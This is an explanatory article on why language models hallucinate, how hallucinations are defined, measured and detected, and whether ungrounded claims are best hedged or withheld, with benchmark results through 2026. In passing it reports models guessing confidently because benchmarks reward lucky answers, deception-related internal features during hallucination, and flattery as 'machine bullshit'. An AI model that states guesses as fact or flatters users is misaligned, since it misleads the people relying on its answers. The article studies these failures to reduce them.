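# Hallucination in language models: why it happens, how to detect it, and whether to mark ungrounded claims as uncertain

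## What counts as a hallucination, and what it means to demote a claim

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that generate text. Most of what they write in answer to ordinary questions is correct, but sometimes they present a plausible claim as fact when it is false or unsupported. Researchers call this hallucination. The wording often doesn't show which claims are hallucinated.

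In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

A developer who catches a claim like this can correct it, remove it, or demote it. To demote the claim is to keep it but present the date as a guess rather than a fact.

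### Where the text comes from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a huge collection of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in this text are not labeled true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language.

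Post-training then turns the result into a useful assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Developers also use this stage to reduce hallucination, with partial success. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) compares the finished models to students who guess in an exam.

What a model "knows" without looking anything up is stored in its parameters. Nobody can verify from outside that a given fact is there, so researchers judge by the model's behaviour. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count knowledge as accessible if at least one rewording of the question or change of settings produces the right answer. Knowledge counts as reliably held only if the model keeps giving the right answer.

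### False to the world, unfaithful to a source, or merely ungrounded

A claim is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. "The museum opened in 1974 and charges nothing" contains two claims.

Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divide hallucinations into two types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world, as the invented birthdays do. A faithfulness hallucination departs from material the model was working from. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second type with a news article about a company that missed its revenue forecast and a summary of the article in which the company beat it.

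"Hallucination" first described output that was unfaithful to a source text. Liu and colleagues trace the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence, to summarisation, where it covered anything the document did not support, even if it was true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to include factual errors.

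A sentence can be a hallucination in one of the two senses but not the other. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might see nothing wrong with it. Liu and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to specify what it treats as the truth and which source takes priority when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

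(Many papers also use "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the source and "extrinsic" for claims the source cannot confirm. Usage drifts here too: Kalai and colleagues apply "extrinsic" to claims that contradict the training data or external reality.)

An ungrounded claim has no support in the supplied sources or in what the model has reliably learned, but it may still be true. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has not learned someone's birthday and guesses 10 September. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and it is ungrounded even if it is right. A grounded claim can also be false, as when a model copies a misprint from a leaflet.

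Definitions of hallucination differ on claims that nobody can verify. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) counts them as fabrications, a subtype of factuality hallucination. Liu and colleagues would mark them "unknown" and not automatically count them as hallucinations. So two careful evaluators could report different hallucination rates for the same text.

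Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

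### One answer, five treatments

An invented case makes the options easier to compare. A visitor gives a model the leaflet of the Skerry Lamp Museum and asks about the place. According to the leaflet, the museum displays 212 lighthouse lamps, some with Fresnel lenses, admission is free, and volunteers staff the desk. The model produces this:

> The museum displays 212 lighthouse lamps. It relies on donations. The Fresnel lens is named after the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel. The museum opened in 1974.

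The number of lamps comes from the leaflet. The sentence about donations is a reasonable inference from free admission and volunteer staff, though a council grant would fit the leaflet equally well. The origin of the lens's name is not in the leaflet, but the model recalled it correctly. The model made up the opening year. Suppose donations do fund the museum, and it opened in 1988.

Someone who checked the answer against the leaflet alone would flag three of the four sentences, including the correct one about Fresnel. If they also checked an encyclopedia, they would confirm the Fresnel sentence and still doubt two claims, the donations and the year. Here is how those two sentences read after each treatment; the other two stay as they are.

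| Treatment | The money | The opening year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | It lives on donations. | The museum opened in 1974. |
| Look up | It lives on donations, according to its accounts. | The museum opened in 1988, according to its website. |
| Delete | – | – |
| Make less specific | It does not live on ticket sales. | The museum opened in the twentieth century. |
| Demote | Since admission is free and volunteers staff the desk, it probably lives on donations. | The museum may have opened in 1974, but that year is a guess. |

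Leaving the answer alone gives the visitor a true sentence and a false one in the same tone. Looking things up gives the best text in the table, but only if someone has published the accounts and the model finds them, which is far from certain for a small museum. Deletion removes the wrong year, but also a true and useful sentence.

Making a claim less specific means replacing it with a weaker one that is more likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. In the museum example, both weakened sentences are true, and the one about ticket sales follows from the leaflet, but the visitor learns less from them.

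Demotion keeps every claim, including the false year, so it helps only if the visitor notices "may" and "guess" and acts on them. The demoted sentence about money includes the reasons for its claim, so the visitor can judge the inference, but there are no reasons to give for the year. A writer could make the same distinction with status labels, which record what a claim rests on: "observed" for the 212 lamps, "derived" for the donations, and "hypothesis" for the year.

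### Hedges and what they should match

A hedge is wording that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". Abstention is declining to answer, or leaving a claim out, because of uncertainty. A confident error is a false claim without a hedge, and some researchers would use the word "hallucination" only for confident errors.

Adding a hedge changes what the text claims. Liu and colleagues insist that anyone splitting an answer into claims for checking must distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". The hedged version is a claim about a probability, and in their view a checker can call it false only if it is specific enough to test, such as "70% likely". "The museum may have opened in 1974" is therefore hard to refute, whether it is an honest guess or a lazy one.

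One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the hedge matches the model's own state. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, set out a way to measure this. First comes intrinsic confidence, or how strongly the model itself favours an answer. The researcher puts the question to the model again k times and counts contradictions:

confidence in a claim = 1 − (number of repeated answers that contradict it ÷ k)

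If the model answers 1974 in three of ten repetitions and gives other years in the rest, its intrinsic confidence in 1974 is 0.3. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. "The museum opened in 1974" might score close to 1, and the demoted version perhaps 0.4. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, averaged over the claims in the answer. Here the gap is about 0.7 for the flat statement and 0.1 for the demoted one. Hedging is faithful when it keeps this gap small for each claim.

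Faithful hedging does not guarantee truth. If the model had produced 1974 ten times out of ten, its intrinsic confidence would be 1, and it would state the wrong year without a hedge.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system that demotes only some claims needs to score how doubtful each one is, and that score can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers a confidence score of 0.8, about eighty should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

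Yona and colleagues show that a score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for picking out errors. If a model is right 60% of the time, a score of 0.6 for every answer is calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers the same number. A hedging rule based on that score would put the same "probably" in front of the 212 lamps and the invented year.

A score can also fail in the opposite way. If it gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, it would separate them perfectly, but anyone who read 0.98 as a 98% chance of being right would be badly misled.

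The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector scores the claims in the museum answer at 0.97 for Fresnel, 0.95 for the lamps, 0.6 for the donations and 0.7 for the year, and only the year is wrong. Fresnel and the lamps score higher than the year, but the donations score lower, so the AUROC is two out of three, or 0.67. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, which is what a detector that scores every claim 0.6 gets.

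Yona and colleagues report in their review that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on realistic factual questions. At that level, a system that demotes low-scoring claims will hedge a fair number of true ones and leave some false ones unhedged.

### The quarrel over the word

Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination", partly because of what it implies about the cause of the errors. The word comes from psychiatry, where, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), it means vivid perception without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a language model has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect. On this view, the model fills a gap from learned patterns without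 detecting it. They concede that fewer people understand "confabulation".

"Confabulation" has also acquired incompatible technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 article in *Nature*, restricts the word to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that names the target of a cancer drug correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that no rephrasing or change of settings corrects. They would call the drug example a "semantic illusion" instead.

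Calling hallucinations "bullshit" attributes them to indifference, since the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech produced without regard to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats hallucination as one form of bullshit, alongside flattery of the user, misleading half-truths and weasel words. Weasel words are a problem for demotion, because a vague hedge can be one. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering factual questions without first assessing the answer for truth, but that they need not do so with suitable guardrails.

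Scott Alexander prefers the word "guess". In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that training rewards lucky answers, so a model gives its best one even when it is unlikely to be right. He had first planned to write "lies", citing research that found deception-related features active inside models while they hallucinate, but decided against it because the model has no better answer to hide. One reader who replied on the blog doubted that such signals show knowledge at all, because people's brain activity can also differ between true and false memories that they endorse equally.

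For demotion, whether the model "knows" it is guessing may matter less than whether its internal state differs when it guesses. If it does, a developer can use that difference to decide when to hedge a claim, even if the model would affirm the guess if asked. If it doesn't, the developer needs a check outside the model to identify doubtful claims.

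## Why models assert what they cannot support

Pretraining discourages a language model from answering "I don't know" when it lacks the information to answer, because the model learns to imitate text, and a sentence about someone's birthday usually contains a date. Post-training could correct this, but developers mostly compare models on tests that give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues analysed both stages mathematically in a 2025 preprint and a 2026 *Nature* paper.

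### Generating valid text is harder than recognising it

Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods from the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will tend to make errors even if the training text contains none.

The proof uses the language model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and erroneous ones, accepting as valid those to which the model gives a probability above a cut-off. A model that generated only valid statements, at about the rates found in its training text, would sort them well. So if the statements can't be sorted well, the model will generate errors.

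The theorem needs a few definitions:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. Both are finite, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- The generation error is the probability that a text produced by the model belongs to E.
- The sorting test draws half its items from the training text, all of them valid, and half evenly from E. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The classification error is the share of test items that it gets wrong.
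- δ is the difference between two probabilities: that the model produces an accepted text, and that the training text contains one.

For any training text without errors and any model,

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an erroneous text or by rejecting a valid one. Each erroneous text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, because the erroneous half is spread evenly over E. The classifier accepts such a text only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each wrongly accepted text therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

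The second case is the valid texts that it rejects. If they account for a share r of the training text, they account for r/2 of the sorting test. The model gives the rejected texts a total probability of at least r − δ. Very little of that can go to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

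Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training text, and a question about it has one right answer, 364 wrong ones and no option to abstain. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is correct on the erroneous half of the test and wrong on the valid half, so the classification error is 0.5. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364, or about 0.997, on the generation error. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 0.997.

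δ measures calibration in a different and weaker sense than the usual one, since it concerns only how often the model produces certain texts. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because it minimises the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to the training texts. Imagine multiplying the probability of every accepted text by a factor s and rescaling so that the total is still 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the training loss at s = 1 has exactly the size of δ. As long as δ is not zero, then, a small change in s would lower the loss, and a flexible enough model can make that change during training.

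### Facts that appear only once

The theorem gives a number only if we know the minimum error rate of the sorting. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, we can find that rate by counting the facts that occur only once in the training data.

The calculation assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently, so that knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. The training data consist of N examples, each a question with either its right answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with its right answer exactly once in the data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N.

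The first step estimates how often a new question will be one that the training data never answered, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we set one training example aside, the remaining data lacks an answer to its question exactly when the example is a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the training data does not answer the next question.

For such a question, training has revealed nothing about the right answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that one may as well imagine someone drawing the answer after training has finished. Whatever the classifier does, its expected error on that question is then one half. Doubling it, as the theorem does, gives one. So 2 × classification error is at least roughly the singleton rate, and with probability of at least 99%,

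generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where the number of wrong answers is that of the question with the fewest. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a training set in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. Before corrections, a pretrained model should then get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for the 364 wrong dates lowers this bound by about 0.5 percentage points. The sampling term lowers it by about 1.5 points with a hundred million examples and almost 12 points with one million, leaving bounds of about 18% and 8%, each less δ. The bound is nearly tight for large training sets, since there is a model with δ = 0 whose error rate, with a hundred million examples, is at most about 20.1%.

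The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose in every 100 examples, 20 people appear once and 8 appear ten times each. The singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 28 people are singletons. The model doesn't have to be wrong about those 20 people. The model that nearly reaches the bound memorises every answer it has seen and guesses only when asked about people whose birthdays never appeared. The singleton rate matters because it indicates how often such questions will come up.

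The bound is consistent with how rarely models get national capitals wrong. Training text mentions most capitals many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

Rarity in the training data doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as publishers' sites, CVs and reference lists, but models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence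 beginning with "He". If both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

### How a model can escape the bound

Most of the assumptions favour the model. Errors should be more common in practice because real training text contains mistakes, users ask questions unlike those in the training data, and a fact can be written in several ways. The bound also depends on δ being small, which abstention can affect.

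A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. Suppose the training text gives real answers to 90% of questions and "I don't know" to the rest. The classifier built from this model accepts only "I don't know" and rejects all the right answers, so 2 × classification error is 0.9. But δ is also 0.9, because the model puts all its probability on "I don't know", while the training text puts only 10% there. The two terms cancel, so the theorem doesn't require this model to make any errors.

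Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that avoids hallucination in the same way. It answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained, because post-training can make δ large.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. The theorem already treats abstentions as valid and allows any number of them. A model that imitates the text learns how often its writers abstained, but the model and the writers don't know the same things.

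Demotion, or marking a claim as uncertain, should be another way to avoid errors, although the theorem doesn't discuss it. "The museum may have opened in 1974, but that year is a guess" is not a plausible falsehood, so it need not belong to E, the set of errors. A model that wrote this way about every fact it had not learned would also depart from its training text, where most people who give an opening year state it without a caveat.

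### Proofs that no model can avoid hallucination

A separate group of arguments comes from computability theory, the study of what any computer program can do. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) assume a "ground truth" function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and they define hallucination as a model's failure to reproduce f.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, including every state each model passes through in training, and list all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Define f so that its output on s₀ differs from that of h₀, its output on s₁ differs from that of h₁, and so on down the list, which makes every model wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, define f on each input sᵢ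 so that it differs from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ. Then h₅, for example, is wrong on s₅ and on every input after it.

The construction is sound, but f is constructed only to contradict the models. The proof doesn't identify a birthday or an opening year that a model cannot get right. Since f allows one output per input, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination wherever f gives something else. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly treats a refusal as a failure to complete the task, even when the task is to generate a sentence that the model is incapable of generating.

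Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add an argument based on an existing problem, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a model answered yes or no to every such question and made only finitely many mistakes. A programmer could put the corrections in a table, check the table first and otherwise use the model. The resulting program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes. This argument also assumes that the model has to answer yes or no.

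A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely. For example, no user would notice if a model failed on every prompt longer than a billion characters, though there are infinitely many such prompts. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, given enough training data of sufficient quality, a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even while the set of failures stays infinite. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

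This result is compatible with the singleton bound because the two describe different amounts of data. Suzuki and colleagues consider the case where the data are sufficient, which for arbitrary facts means that they already cover nearly everything people will ask. The singleton rate is then also close to zero. For birthdays in obituaries and notes of town meetings, there may never be enough data.

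*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) asks what remains of the impossibility of avoiding all errors when a system may abstain. The system can then avoid errors by always abstaining, so the limit applies to how many questions it can answer. Suppose a program always responds "yes", "no" or "abstain" to statements in a formal theory of arithmetic, and that it answers "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. The statements it answers with "yes" would form a computable set that contains everything provable and nothing refutable. Logicians have known for decades that no such set exists. So any program that always gives one of these responses must abstain or be wrong on some statements that the theory can prove or refute.

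Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case theorem and does not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. The theorem also does not hold for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, where an algorithm can settle every statement. None of these proofs explains why a model invents the opening year of a museum, since a lookup table could hold that year and a model that lacks it could decline to answer.

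### Why guessing pays in tests

Post-training can remove hallucinations, but many survive it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever q is greater than zero.

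"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An answer containing hallucinations could therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know".

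On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

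Penalties for errors are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A guess earns q − L(1 − q) on average, which is above zero when

q > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

With no penalty, t is 0 and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. A grader can create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. Suppose the model in the museum example has a 30% chance of being right about 1974. Under ordinary grading, a guess earns 0.3 points on average. With a penalty of 1, it loses 0.4 points on average, so the model should abstain.

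Kalai and colleagues add the step of stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A model that has to infer the penalty can lose points by abstaining or guessing too often, whereas one that is told the penalty can adjust. When the instructions told both OpenAI models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

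### Testing the open rubric

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four frontier reasoning models to see which form of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple measure against hallucination. Under this measure, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it returns the first one, and if not, it abstains.

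The table gives the results without and with this consistency check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The prompt stated the rule for the results in the last two columns. Subtracting the published score under a penalty of 1 from the published accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Correct, rule stated, no penalty | Score, rule stated, penalty 1 |
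|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, even though it removed roughly two thirds of the wrong answers from three of them and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who cared about a leaderboard would therefore leave it out. When the question stated the grading rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

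The gain of one or two points at zero penalty came from a different check. Abstaining makes no sense when the instructions are to guess, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The result shows that a model can use the same pair of answers in different ways, depending on the rule, and so need not lose accuracy on a test that rewards guessing.

Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 without the rule in the prompt and 0.22 with it, about the same as with the check alone (0.21). GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

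The results show that an open rubric would reward a developer for reducing hallucination. Because no model in this experiment was trained under the new scoring, they do not show how much hallucination would fall if leaderboards adopted the rubric. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics also have an advantage, since chatbot users rarely specify how confident an answer should be.

A larger problem for marking claims as uncertain is that the scoring recognises only correct answers, errors and abstentions, so a grader has to count "I would guess 1974" as one of the three. Kalai and colleagues would like evaluations to handle such phrases, but they write that in many applications it may be better to withhold an answer with very low confidence, particularly from users who ignore warnings.

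### What happens inside the model

The incentives explain why a model might learn to guess, but not how it comes to answer one question and decline another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress them, and the model answers. When the question named Michael Batkin, an invented person, these default features stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers activated the known-entity features themselves, the model claimed that Batkin was a chess player.

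This suggests that a model can hallucinate without any intervention when it has seen a name often enough to recognise it but has never learned the fact in question. Recognising the name switches off the refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known one that he had not written. If this mechanism is common, questions about obscure details of moderately famous people are riskier than questions about complete strangers.

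Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for where the decision to answer or abstain goes wrong. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. For each question, they took the model's highest score for a first token that begins an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

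The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. It separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried information about whether they could answer. But the difference was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues fitted an adjustable gate to each component of the model and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then pushed the gates open or closed and noted which ones resisted. Typically about 5% of the components mattered. Those that promoted answering tended to act in the earlier layers of the network. Those that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the existing tendency to answer. Even multiplying the output of the abstaining components by a thousand left the number of unsupported answers largely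 unchanged.

A model's internal state often differs when it guesses at an unanswerable question, and the failure to abstain lies partly in how the model uses that information. A small classifier trained on the activity of the relevant components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own preference at deciding whether to answer or abstain. It is less clear whether the same holds for an ordinary fact that the model has failed to learn, because the tests used questions that had no answer or were missing the evidence.

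### Teaching a finished model new facts

Post-training can also cause hallucination more directly. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. If some of those examples contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, fine-tuning trains it to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues tested how fine-tuning a model on new information affects hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the result, simple fine-tuning could reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. The model was slow to learn the unfamiliar facts, and hallucination increased as it finally learned them, so stopping the training early avoided much of the increase.

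The experiment used a model that is now several generations old, and fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs is only one part of current post-training. Still, the practical lesson is that examples should reward an answer only where the model has grounds for one. Some later work rewards models for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

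### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps when those steps can produce the answer. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3" in ten trials. A language model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. According to Kalai and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably because it spells the word out and then checks each letter.

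Reasoning step by step cannot recover a birthday that was missing from the training data. It could still help the model detect that it has no grounds for an answer, but the evidence on this is mixed. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but Nguyen and colleagues cite large-scale evaluations in which extended reasoning did not reliably make models abstain when they should.

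The SimpleQA results support the same conclusion. All four frontier models in the open-rubric experiment were reasoning models, yet without the consistency check they answered 28% to 47% of the questions incorrectly. Two, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, almost never abstained. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini also reason before answering, but one abstained on 2.6% of questions and the other on 63.2%. Reasoning alone cannot explain a gap that large. The behavior a developer rewards during training seems a more likely cause, though the comparison doesn't isolate it, and newer models may behave differently.

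## Counting ungrounded claims, with and without hedges

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. That was the highest share on the April 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 also had a hallucination rate of 86% on the same test. The two percentages can both be right because they have different denominators.

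### What the rate is a share of

To build the test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, drew 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The current definition of the hallucination rate, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

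The denominator leaves out the correct answers. GPT-5.5's two figures imply about 57 right answers, 37 wrong ones and 6 abstentions per 100 questions, if we count any partial answers as abstentions. The 37 wrong answers are 37% of all its responses, but 86% of the 43 responses that weren't correct.

The table sets these results beside those of an invented model that knows slightly less and abstains far more often.

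| Measure | 57 right, 37 wrong, 6 abstentions | 50 right, 10 wrong, 40 abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Right ÷ all questions (accuracy) | 57% | 50% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 39% | 17% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 86% | 20% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions (net score) | 20 | 40 |

To decide whether to trust an answer, a user needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate instead measures how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't have the right one. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones would have a rate of 100%. A model with 5 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 90 abstentions would have a rate of about 5%, although half the answers it gave were wrong.

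Reports of such a figure can easily omit its denominator. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Google's model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but the rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The same article lists the model among those that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which leaves at most 55%. The model was therefore wrong on no more than 2.3% of all the questions (4.2% of 55%).

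### Where the leading models stand

In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led AA-Omniscience with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, a little over half of those it didn't get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, but they answered fewer questions correctly than Claude. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, had the third lowest rate, at 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still have a low hallucination rate if it abstains on most of the others.

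The leading models have improved a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 now gives six or seven right answers for each wrong one. In October 2026 the company removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to distinguish between models, and most models' scores fell, so easier questions can't explain the improvement.

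The choice of questions also affects accuracy and net score. If we remove 20 of the questions that GPT-5.5 got right in the example above, its accuracy drops from 57% to 46% and its net score from 20 to 0. Its hallucination rate is still 86%, because that rate excludes right answers.

Scores would also be too high if models had memorised the published questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions and found that they were on average only 0.2 points lower on the public ones.

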